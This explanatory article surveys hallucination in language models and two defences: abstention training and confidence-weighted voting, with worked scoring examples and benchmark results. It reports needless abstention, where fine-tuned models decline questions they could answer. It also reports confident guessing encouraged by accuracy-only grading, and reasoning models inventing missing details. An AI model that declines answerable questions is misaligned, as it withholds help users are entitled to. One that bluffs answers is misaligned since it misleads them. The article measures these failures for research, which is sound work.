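# Abstention training and confidence-weighted voting as defences against hallucination in language models

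## Hallucination, abstention and repeated sampling

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce false answers that sound as fluent and confident as true ones. A *hallucination* is a plausible, confidently stated claim that is false. Developers can make hallucinations rarer in several ways, such as by connecting the model to a search engine. Two other defences use what the model has already learned. One trains the model to decline when its answer would probably be wrong. The other draws several answers to the same question and combines them, sometimes weighting each by a confidence score.

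Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a typical case of hallucination in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots asked where the letters came from or said it did not know.

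That last reply would have been an *abstention*, a response that declines to answer all or part of the question. Many researchers use the word more broadly. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention in terms of the query, the model's capabilities and human values, so refusing a dangerous request also counts. But abstention defends against hallucination only when the model withholds an answer that is probably false, and a model that refuses to help with a poison may well be able to give the correct recipe.

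Models have tended to be better at refusing than at abstaining. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (2024) describes a benchmark, CoCoNot, that mixes unsafe requests with incomplete and indeterminate ones. The models in that study seldom complied with the unsafe requests but complied more often with the others. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found the same weakness in the leading models of its time, which often gave definite responses when they should have asked for clarification or expressed uncertainty. However, the two behaviours are not fully separate inside the model. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a vector to a model's internal activations could promote or suppress one kind of withholding, but it also shifted the other kinds.

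### How one question gets several answers

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all tokens, and T is the *temperature*, which the model's operator can set. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation with the longer text. If three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at a temperature of 1, the same scores give about 66%, 24% and 11% at 0.5, and about 42%, 32% and 26% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most probable token approaches 100%.

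At any ordinary temperature, two runs on the same question can diverge at an early token, and everything after that token depends on it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the work with the PGGB example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. They also asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Over ten independent trials the model answered 2 or 3, although the word contains only one D.

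These two failures look quite different under repeated sampling. The birthdays scatter, which is a warning sign, while the letter counts cluster on a couple of wrong values. *Error concentration* is the tendency of a model's wrong answers to one question to coincide. It matters a great deal for *majority voting* (also called self-consistency), which returns the most frequent of several sampled answers even if that answer has less than half the votes. *Agreement* is the share of samples that match the most frequent answer. High agreement on the number of Ds would have been no evidence that the count was correct.

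### How training changes the answers

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers then adjust the resulting base model in a second stage, *post-training*. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) list reducing hallucinations among the important goals of post-training. Two post-training techniques recur in work on abstention.

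*Supervised fine-tuning* continues training a model on a smaller set of chosen examples, each a prompt with the response that the developer wants. For each token in the response, the model assigns a probability p to the correct next token, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the average of −log p. A token with a probability of 50% contributes a loss of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 1% contributes about 4.6, so the tokens to which the model gave low probabilities generally influence the adjustment most. To teach abstention this way, a developer must decide which questions should be answered with "I don't know" and include examples of them in the training set.

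*Reinforcement learning* needs no example responses. The model samples its own, a grader gives each one a number, the *reward*, and the training procedure makes the better-rewarded responses more probable. One common variant compares each response only with others to the same question. If r is the reward of a response, its *group-normalised advantage* is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

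If two of eight responses to a question are correct, with a reward of 1, and six are wrong, with a reward of 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the update makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With rewards of only 1 and 0, "I don't know" would earn no more than a wrong answer, so a *ternary reward* assigns separate values to correct, abstaining and wrong responses.

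### Confidence, coverage and selective risk

Abstaining at the right moments requires a *confidence signal*, a number used to estimate whether an answer is right. It can be a probability that the model states in words, the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, or the agreement among several samples. A signal has good *calibration* if its values match the frequency of correct answers, so that 70% of answers with a confidence of 70% are correct. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster, on whose "30%" days it should rain about 30% of the time. But a calibrated signal may not help identify errors. A model that is right on 40% of questions and assigns a confidence of 40% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its signal can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues also describe a model that is always wrong and always reports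 a confidence of 0%, which hallucinates on every question with a calibration error of zero.

The effects of abstaining can be measured by *coverage*, the share of questions that the model answers, and *selective risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In one condition, they told the models that only correct answers earn credit, so they should guess when unsure. Coverage and selective risk can be calculated from the published shares.

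| | GPT-5-mini, no instruction | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.7% | 76.8% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Coverage | 36.8% | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| Selective risk | 57% | 78% | 79% |

The two columns for GPT-5-mini show the same model with and without abstention. Abstaining cut wrong answers by 56 percentage points and correct answers by about 6. The model would have been right on roughly one in ten of the questions it skipped, compared with 43% of those it answered. Its abstentions were therefore far from random, but they were not nearly sufficient, because more than half of its remaining answers were still false.

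### Why clean training data still leaves errors

It would be natural to blame hallucinations on falsehoods in the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining produces errors even if that text contains no falsehood at all. Their argument turns the generation of text into a yes-or-no test. Mix true statements from the training distribution with an equal share of random false ones, and use the language model as the judge: a statement passes as valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Every false statement that passes is one that the model generates with at least twice the weight that the statement has in the test. Every true statement that fails has received too little probability from the model. If the model's total probability below the threshold matches that of the training text, the missing share must sit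 mostly on false statements, since there are far more of them than of true ones. This gives

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate in the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training text place above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

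A model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will generate false ones. Whether it can tell them apart depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows rules that a model can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares learning birthdays to labelling photographs of pets with each pet's date of birth, a task in which skill at recognising pets would not help.

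For arbitrary facts of this kind, the bound rests on an estimator due to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once estimates the probability that the next observation will be new. If many of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then many other people's birthdays do not appear at all, and a model that imitates the text will supply dates for those people too. The hallucination rate on such facts is therefore at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

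The full theorem has correction terms. With N training examples and a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ (once-seen share) − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples and a δ of zero, the corrections come to about 2 percentage points, and the floor in the example is 18%. With one million examples it is below 8%, so "roughly" carries some weight. The theorem comes with a near-matching upper bound: some calibrated learning procedure attains an error rate close to the once-seen share, so no much stronger floor could hold in this setting.

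The setting is stylised. The training data contain no errors. Each question has a single correct answer, which is picked uniformly at random, independently of all other questions, and can be written in only one way. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training examples are question-and-answer pairs from the same distribution as the questions the model will later face. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher where it fails. The assumption that answers are random can instead overstate the error rate. The original version of the bound, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), has a similar condition, under which all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues object to that condition in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026).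 They argue that structure in the sciences makes some unseen statements much more plausible than others, so a model can sometimes reach a truth it never saw.

The floor is only a minimum, so errors can also have other causes. Country capitals appear so often in text that the once-seen share is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Titles of books and articles also tend to recur, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model represents such facts poorly. They explain the letter-counting failures similarly, since a model processes tokens and has no direct access to letters.

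Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained simple models, which predict each item only from the previous one, on 10,000 facts about films. As the once-seen share went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half the slope that the share alone would suggest, but miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose. Four small transformer models (the largest were T5-Large and GPT2-Large), fine-tuned on synthetic biographies, also hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once. These results support the trend but don't test the exact bound. Miao and Kearns found that the coefficients varied with the model and the data, and treated the inequality as a guide. Kalai and Vempala, whose theory the paper tested, reviewed it.

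A defence can reduce hallucination by increasing δ. A model that always outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, and it satisfies the theorem because its output no longer resembles the training text, which makes its δ close to 1. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a well-aligned model to be poorly calibrated in this sense. This kind of calibration concerns probabilities over whole texts, so a model can lack it and still report well-calibrated confidence. The floor thus applies to pretrained models, and post-training can bring hallucination below it, although evaluations that count only correct answers reward guessing.

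### Where the two defences act

Abstention training changes a model's weights so that it either answers or declines in a single response. After training, each question takes no more compute to answer than before. Voting is applied when the model answers, without changing its weights, and takes compute for every sample generated. *Confidence-weighted voting* counts each sampled answer in proportion to its confidence signal instead of giving each answer one vote.

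Both defences need a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. For abstention, the signal must distinguish questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, while for weighted voting it must distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which is called *within-question discrimination*. A signal that is 0.9 for every answer to an easy question and 0.2 for every answer to a hard one could be excellent for deciding when to abstain, but using it to weight votes would have no effect because all answers to a given question would count equally. Plain majority voting needs no separate score, and relies on the right answer appearing more often than any single wrong one.

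## When abstaining scores better than answering

Whether a model should give an answer that it is unsure of depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. The number λ is the *error penalty*. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − λ(1 − p)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is better when this expression is positive. Rearranging gives

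p > λ/(1 + λ) = t

where t is the *correctness threshold*. Conversely, a threshold of t corresponds to a penalty of t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 90% corresponds to a loss of 9 points per mistake.

If an answer is 60% likely to be right and there is no penalty for being wrong, the threshold is zero and answering scores 0.6 points on average. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.5 and answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is still more than the zero points for abstaining. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 0.75 and answering scores 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should abstain, even though its knowledge is the same in all three cases.

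This rule is much older than language models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits it to Chow, who published on the optimal use of a "reject" option in 1970. Researchers now use several scoring scales for it. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), with a confidence threshold of t, a correct answer earns 1 − t, a mistake loses t and an abstention earns 0. At a threshold of 85%, a correct answer therefore earns 0.15 points. This is the penalty version with every score multiplied by 1 − t, so the best decision is the same, but scores from studies that use different scales must be converted before they can be compared.

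The rule rewards abstaining at the right times, but the model has to estimate p itself. A model that estimates a 90% chance of being right when the true figure is 40% will follow the rule perfectly and still lose points.

### Trading coverage for selective risk

Raising the confidence threshold makes a model answer fewer questions and make fewer errors. For example, suppose a model faces 100 questions in five groups of 20. If it answered them all, it would get 95% right in the easiest group and 80%, 60%, 40% and 10% in the successively harder ones, and it knows its chance of being right in each group. The table shows the results at four thresholds and the total score under four penalties.

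| Threshold | Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Selective risk | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 | Score, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 57 | 43 | 43% | 57 | 14 | −72 | −330 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 47 | 13 | 22% | 47 | 34 | 8 | −70 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 35 | 5 | 12.5% | 35 | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 19 | 1 | 5% | 19 | 18 | 16 | 10 |

Each threshold scores best under its own penalty but not under the others. As the threshold rises, further increases also remove fewer wrong answers for each correct answer lost. Moving from 0 to 0.5 removes 30 wrong answers and 10 correct ones, while moving from 0.75 to 0.9 removes 4 wrong answers and 16 correct ones.

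All of this depends on how well the confidence signal separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. If the model could not tell the five groups apart, it would assign 57% confidence to every question, so it would answer everything at a threshold of 0.5 and nothing at 0.75. If the signal were random, a higher threshold would reduce coverage without lowering selective risk, which would stay at about 43%.

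A model that always abstains scores zero under every penalty, which makes it a useful baseline. Some algebra gives the average score per question as

coverage × (1 − selective risk − t)/(1 − t)

A model therefore scores higher than it would by always abstaining only if the share of its answers that are correct exceeds t. At a penalty of 3, for example, that share must exceed 75%.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

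Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Because the penalty for a wrong answer is zero, the threshold for answering is also zero, and any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model believes about the correct answer. It also holds for models with access to a search engine when the search doesn't settle the question.

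The gain in accuracy from guessing can be tiny. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, so a model that guesses 10,000 unknown birthdays will get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong on average. Its accuracy on those questions rises from 0% to 0.27%, which ranks it above an otherwise identical model that abstained every time.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repair) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade each response from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair response containing hallucinations. Four of the ten used language models as graders, which can occasionally mark a false answer as correct and so slightly raise the expected score for bluffing.

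Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training because developers optimise models for tests that reward guessing. The survey supports the claim about the tests. It is harder to establish how strongly those tests shape training, and OpenAI itself has released a model that gave up some accuracy to abstain. When Kalai and colleagues announced their preprint in September 2025, they compared two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The figures differ somewhat from those of their later experiment, but the pattern is the same. The scores below, per 100 questions, are calculated from the published percentages.

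| | Abstained | Correct | Wrong | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| Always abstaining | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini is 2 percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the ranking. At a penalty of 1, though, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores lower than it would by always abstaining, because only 46% of the answers it gave were correct. The penalty was applied after the models had answered, so these scores can't show whether either model would have adapted to it.

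### Stating the penalty in the question

India's JEE and NEET entrance exams deduct points for wrong answers and tell candidates so in advance, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose the same for language models, with the scoring rule included in the question. They call this an *open rubric* in their 2026 paper in *Nature*. In their preprint, they suggest adding an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, along with the points for each outcome. They suggest thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. (The preprint prints 2 for the middle penalty, but its formula gives 3.) The *Nature* version expresses the rule as a reward, with t points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

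A benchmark that doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers still favours some level of caution, but the model can't know which, and no model will be best at every level unless it is always right. Stating the penalty allows a single model to be best at every level by answering exactly those questions on which its chance of being right exceeds t. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*. Researchers can check it by comparing correct and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence. Kalai and colleagues also want open rubrics in the benchmarks that developers already use, because adding another specialised hallucination test would do little while many other benchmarks reward guessing.

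Models have not followed such instructions well. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google four-option multiple-choice questions and told them the rewards and penalties. In one extreme condition, a mistake lost a point and a correct answer earned nothing, so answering could never help. The models still abstained on only 6–42% of GPQA questions. When a correct answer earned a point and a mistake had no penalty, they still declined some questions.

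The models could do the arithmetic. When Wu and colleagues gave them an equivalent gamble with no question to answer, they declined 93–99% of the time in the condition where playing could only lose. Their difficulty seemed to be in combining the calculation with the rest of the task. In one sampled output, a model stated 95% confidence but declined to answer because a mistake would lose 8 points, although answering would have gained 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points on average.

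Wu and colleagues then split the task into separate calls, one to answer the question, one to estimate confidence and one to decide whether to abstain. At a penalty of 8, this raised the average score on GPQA from −3.47 to −1.31, a large gain but still below the zero that constant abstention would have scored. The split also made the models too cautious when guessing was the better strategy, and their average scores in those conditions fell slightly.

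The *Nature* paper reports a similar shortfall in newer models. According to Moon, its four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all still answered too many questions and scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. By the formula above, fewer than 75% of their answers were correct at the 0.75 threshold, where the penalty is 3, and fewer than 90% at the 0.9 threshold, where the penalty is 9. The paper tries a consistency check on two sampled answers as a remedy.

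Small models may not abstain more when the threshold rises. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved at different stages of post-training. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points.

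The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy could not fully explain this. In a further test, Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. A high abstention rate under an open rubric is therefore weak evidence that a model is weighing risks, since the model may be reacting to the mention of abstention. Moon recommends also reporting whether decisions change with the threshold and which questions the model chooses to answer.

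### AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate

The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs a large benchmark with a penalty for mistakes. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without search. The prompt tells them to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it does not set out an explicit threshold. The benchmark has two main measures besides accuracy:

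net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / (all questions)

hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − correct)

The net score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, which gives a confidence threshold of 50%. Partly correct answers score zero, like abstentions. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among questions the model failed to answer correctly, while selective risk is the share of wrong answers among those it attempted.

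The table covers four models from November 2025. The hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The last two columns are calculated from the others, except for the score of 4.8, which was published.

| | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
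| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models tested, but it answered fewer than one question in six correctly and gave more wrong answers than correct ones. A program that always outputs "I don't know" would have a hallucination rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a program would also have come fourth out of 36 with a net score of zero, since only three models scored above that.

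The hallucination rate is informative only alongside accuracy, because it can also make a more knowledgeable model look worse. Suppose two models each answer 10% of the questions wrongly, but one is right on 30% and the other on 80%. Their hallucination rates are 14% and 50%, because the more knowledgeable model has fewer questions left to abstain on.

The best net score has since risen from 4.8 to 54. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The two editions have different questions, so their scores aren't exactly comparable. But the change of questions can't explain the rise, because the new edition dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the old one. Leaked questions don't seem to explain it either, since net scores across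 86 models averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

Claude Fable 5.1 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 9 points on plain accuracy, but Carbon leads by 8 when there is a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Fable had the highest accuracy, 68%, and its net score of 46 implies that it was wrong on about 22% of the questions. Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, so it must have been right on fewer than half the questions.

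The leaders know more and give fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus did a year earlier. The scores do not show what caused either change. Larger models, better pretraining data, more reasoning before answering and direct training to abstain could each have contributed.

### Questions that have no right answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, but some questions outside it have none, because they leave out necessary information, rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. No definite answer to such a question can be right, so p is zero and abstaining scores better under any positive penalty for a wrong answer. The difficulty is in recognising these questions.

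*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al.) tests whether models abstain on unanswerable questions. It has more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets, mixed with answerable ones. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog whose vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers made others by deleting everything before the final question in problems from mathematics and science tests. Asking for the missing information or pointing out a false premise counts as abstaining. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A language model judges the responses, and its judgements matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

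Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of well-known unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models did hardly better, and the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 performed almost the same on average. A prompt describing when to abstain helped without causing much unnecessary abstention.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length before answering with the ordinary models they were made from, and found that reasoning training had reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where these models had improved most. Often the model made up the missing information and then solved the problem. Letting one of the models reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell.

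The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this, finding that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in reinforcement learning reduces abstention. In mathematics, models are typically rewarded only for a correct final answer, which is plain accuracy with a threshold of zero. A series of checkpoints from the open model Tülu 3 fits this explanation. Abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and during training on preference data, which mark some responses as better than others, then declined during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The evidence is indirect, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 24% may not apply to current ones.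 Models that reason before answering can still abstain often. On SimpleQA, o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52%, and both reason first. If the reward is the cause, a reward based on Chow's rule, with a real penalty for wrong answers, should reduce the problem.

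## Fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know"

A developer can also teach abstention without a reward, by fine-tuning a model on examples of when to answer and when to decline. Each model needs its own training set, because a large model may correctly answer a question that a smaller one always gets wrong.

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the model a set of questions with known reference answers, once or several times each, before any training.
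2. Grade each response against the reference answer.
3. Mark a question as known if the model did well enough on it, and as unknown otherwise.
4. Write a target response for each question according to its mark.
5. Fine-tune the model on the questions and targets.

"Known" describes only the model's behaviour in step 1. A question can count as known because the model guessed correctly, or as unknown because the model recalls the answer only when the question is worded differently.

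The table shows what happens to two questions from ParaRel, a dataset of simple facts, if the model answers the first correctly and answers "Music" to the second.

| | Known question | Unknown question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which country is Georgi Parvanov a citizen of? | What field does Lee Alvin DuBridge work in? |
| Model's answer before training | Bulgaria | Music |
| Reference answer | Bulgaria | Physics |
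| Target with a statement of certainty | Bulgaria, then "I am sure" | Physics, then "I am unsure" |
| Target with a refusal | Bulgaria | I do not know the answer |

In longer answers, the target can instead leave out only the doubtful claims.

### R-Tuning

The best-known version of this procedure trains the model on targets that include a statement of certainty. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model each question once and compared its answer with the reference. Every target contained the reference answer, a question about whether the model was sure, and then "I am sure" if the model's answer had matched the reference or "I am unsure" if it had not. After training, the model answers a question, and the software then appends the certainty question for the model to complete.

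Grading a single answer per question makes the labels noisy, because a question the model gets right 40% of the time has a 40% chance of being labelled "sure". But over many similar questions, the training loss is lowest when the model gives "sure" a probability of 40%, so that probability can serve as a confidence signal. Using only the more likely of the two words amounts to counting the model as sure when its chance of being correct is above about 50%.

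Zhang, Diao and colleagues tested R-Tuning on three early open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They ranked the answers by confidence and measured how well this placed correct answers above wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning, which trains models on the reference answers, in 10 of 12 comparisons, though often by less than a point. Models trained with R-Tuning also declined 87–99% of questions with false premises or invented concepts, compared with 1–35% after ordinary fine-tuning. Those tests contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

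R-Tuning now mostly serves as a baseline for newer methods, as in *FaithRL* (2026). In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran it on three newer models and three sets of factual questions, counting "I am unsure" as an abstention. Coverage ranged from 15% to 74%, and selective risk averaged 29%. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, 41–46% of the answers were wrong. Withholding the original model's least certain answers, without fine-tuning, gave an average selective risk of 24% at the same coverage, and the risk was lower than R-Tuning's in all nine combinations of model and question set.

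### Replacing the answer with a refusal

Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions in the training targets with one of 16 phrases, such as "It is impossible to know". The scores below are per 100 ParaRel questions for their 13-billion-parameter model, calculated from the published accuracy and answer rates.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
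|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67 | 33 | 0 | 33 | −34 |
| Fine-tuning with refusals | 38 | 6 | 56 | 33 | 21 |

The refusals removed about 28 wrong answers and 28 correct ones, so they raise the score only if the error penalty is above about 1.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues preferred the statement of certainty to refusals, partly because refusal targets discard the reference answers to the unknown questions. A model trained on refusals also gives either an answer or an expression of doubt. When a model gives both, an operator can decide after training how much doubt to tolerate.

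### Setting the cut-off

Asking each question several times gives a finer label. If c of k sampled answers are correct, the share c/k estimates the model's accuracy on that question, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes. The developer then picks a cut-off and sets a refusal as the target for every question with a lower share. The table shows the chance that a question counts as known under four rules, assuming the samples are independent.

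| Model's true accuracy on the question | One sample, correct | At least 1 of 10 correct | At least 5 of 10 correct | All 10 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 0.2% | about 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | 15% | about 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 62% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | about 100% | 99% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | about 100% | about 100% | 60% |

The cut-off therefore implicitly sets an error penalty. If all ten samples must be correct, a question has an even chance of counting as known when the model's accuracy on it is about 93%. By Chow's rule, answering only above 93% makes sense if a mistake loses about 14 points. If one correct sample in ten is enough, the accuracy that gives an even chance drops to about 7%, which corresponds to a penalty of only 0.07 points.

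Researchers have set the cut-off at both extremes. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and counted a question as known only if the original model answered it correctly ten times out of ten. The trained model answered 29% of the test questions correctly and 6% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. It abstained on 84% of the unknown questions, but also on 43% of the known ones. As the researchers raised the cut-off, correct answers fell and abstentions on unknown questions rose.

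Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, marked a question as known if at least one of ten answers was correct. They trained Llama 2 13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions and compared several kinds of training target. In the table, useful abstention is the share of abstentions among questions neither the original nor the trained model answered correctly. Needless abstention is the share of abstentions among questions the original model answered correctly.

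| | Useful abstention | Needless abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that permits "I don't know", no training | 34% | 13% |
| Refusal if no sample was correct | 48% | 10% |
| Same cut-off, with confidence stated in words | 59% | 11% |
| Separate training example for each sample | 68% | 16% |

The last method has no cut-off. If seven of ten samples are correct, the training set contains seven copies of the question with a correct answer and three with a refusal. The model learns to decline that question about 30% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it gives only its most likely response, so the method probably acts like a cut-off near 50% correct. This would explain why both kinds of abstention rose.

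### Needless abstention

This training usually makes models abstain on some questions they could answer, and preference data can reduce the problem. Cheng and colleagues sampled new answers from a fine-tuned model, then trained it on pairs of responses that ranked correct answers above refusals on known questions and refusals above wrong answers on unknown ones. Correct answers on TriviaQA rose from 29% to 39%, while abstentions on unknown questions fell from 46% of the test set to 39%.

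*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that can look up documents, compared three models before and after their developers fine-tuned them for abstention. For one of them, Trust-Align 3B, the rate of correct abstention rose from 36% to 89%, but the fine-tuned model attempted only 44% of the answerable questions. All three fine-tuned models lay on or near the best trade-off between abstaining and answering that other models had already reached, so fine-tuning had made them more cautious but not much better at choosing when to abstain.

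### Labels that describe an earlier model

The labels record what the model could answer before training, but training changes what it can answer. On ParaRel, the original 13-billion-parameter model in the R-Tuning experiments got 42% of the test questions right, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 67%. Some of the gain may come only from learning the expected form of an answer. The version trained on refusals answered just 44% of the questions, close to the original model's accuracy and well below that of the ordinarily fine-tuned model. It seems to have learned the original model's limits rather than its own limits after training.

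R-Tuning's targets make this worse because they teach the model the answer to an unknown question and label it "unsure" in the same example. Later training can also make the labels outdated, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that collecting them is expensive.

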